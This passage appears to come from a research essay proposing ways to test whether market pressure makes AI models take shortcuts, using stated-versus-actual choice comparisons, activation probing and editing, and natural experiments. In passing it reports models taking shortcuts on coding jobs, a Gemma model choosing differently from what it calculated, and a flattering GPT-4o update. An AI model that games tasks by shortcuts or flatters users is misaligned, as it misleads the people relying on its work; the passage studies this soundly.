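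A model's stated preferences may not predict its behavior. For example, a Gemma model calculated the right button and then pressed another. Until researchers test how well stated preferences predict behavior, a questionnaire about money is a poor substitute for watching an agent work. They could ask a coding agent which of two repairs it would choose, give it the job in a fresh session, and count how often its stated choice matches the repair it makes.

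Reading a network's internal activity can help with the remaining uncertainty if researchers also edit that activity. Suppose a probe can detect from an agent's internal activity that other code in the file also uses xrange. Researchers could then edit the activity to represent a file with no other uses. If the agent still writes the same patch, the information probably didn't affect its choice, although the edit may have missed another copy of it. If the same edit does change the patch after the agent is trained on longer-term rewards, the network probably had the information all along and has learned to act on it.

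### Testing for pressure from outside

Suppose two companies use the same training recipe, choose the same model version and run it with the same settings. One has a patient owner and the other has investors who want growth this quarter. If funding and competition act only through those three things, the two models should behave alike, apart from chance:

P(shortcut | recipe, version, settings, pressure) = P(shortcut | recipe, version, settings)

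Statisticians say that the recipe, version and settings "screen off" the pressure. Taken literally, the equation is almost certainly true, because a change in the owner's share price doesn't change a network's weights. A model might learn from its training text that its developer is short of money, but that text is part of the recipe.

The test is more useful for checking whether a list of causes is complete. If two companies match on everything they disclose but their models still differ by more than chance, an undisclosed factor must contribute, such as a penalty for long answers. The comparison has to cover individual tasks as well as averages, because Huang and Cai found that models with similar average scores can give in on different questions.

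Even a perfect match wouldn't rule out the market as a cause, because market pressure may have led both companies to choose short-term rewards. To test that, researchers would have to see how training recipes change when market pressure changes.

Outsiders can rarely run either test. They would need the training data, the rewards, the versions a company rejected and the limits in its products, and companies have commercial reasons to keep these private. The three models that Yang and colleagues studied are exceptions, because their training recipes, most of their training data and copies from each stage of training are public. But two of them come from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, so they are a poor sample for studying commercial pressure.

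A more practical check is to compare products from two companies that run the same open model. Any consistent difference must come from the settings or the surrounding software. That difference could be large, since Chen and colleagues found that two models did much less per simulated day in a different scaffold.

Changes in a company's circumstances can sometimes stand in for an experiment. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company stops selling monthly subscriptions and starts charging for each finished job. Over the next year, its models' shortcut rate falls from 50% to 35%, while the rate at a rival that kept its prices falls from 48% to 42%. Subtracting the rival's 6-point improvement leaves 9 points that the new pricing might explain. This estimate assumes that both companies would otherwise have improved equally. Researchers would also have to give every model the same jobs,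 since the new pricing might attract customers with different work.

A forced early release could show whether more development time reduces shortcuts. If a leak makes a company release a model three months early, and the version it had planned follows later, researchers can compare the two on the same jobs and in the same scaffold. The later version may be more capable overall, so they should check whether shortcuts fell more than other errors did. The comparison wouldn't be fair if the company hurried because the model was doing unusually well, or waited because it had found a fault.

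OpenAI replaced the flattering GPT-4o update with another version within days, while its investors and rivals stayed the same. The replacement is therefore a reasonable natural experiment on the effect of the model version, but it can't show how much competition had influenced OpenAI's choice of the flattering version.
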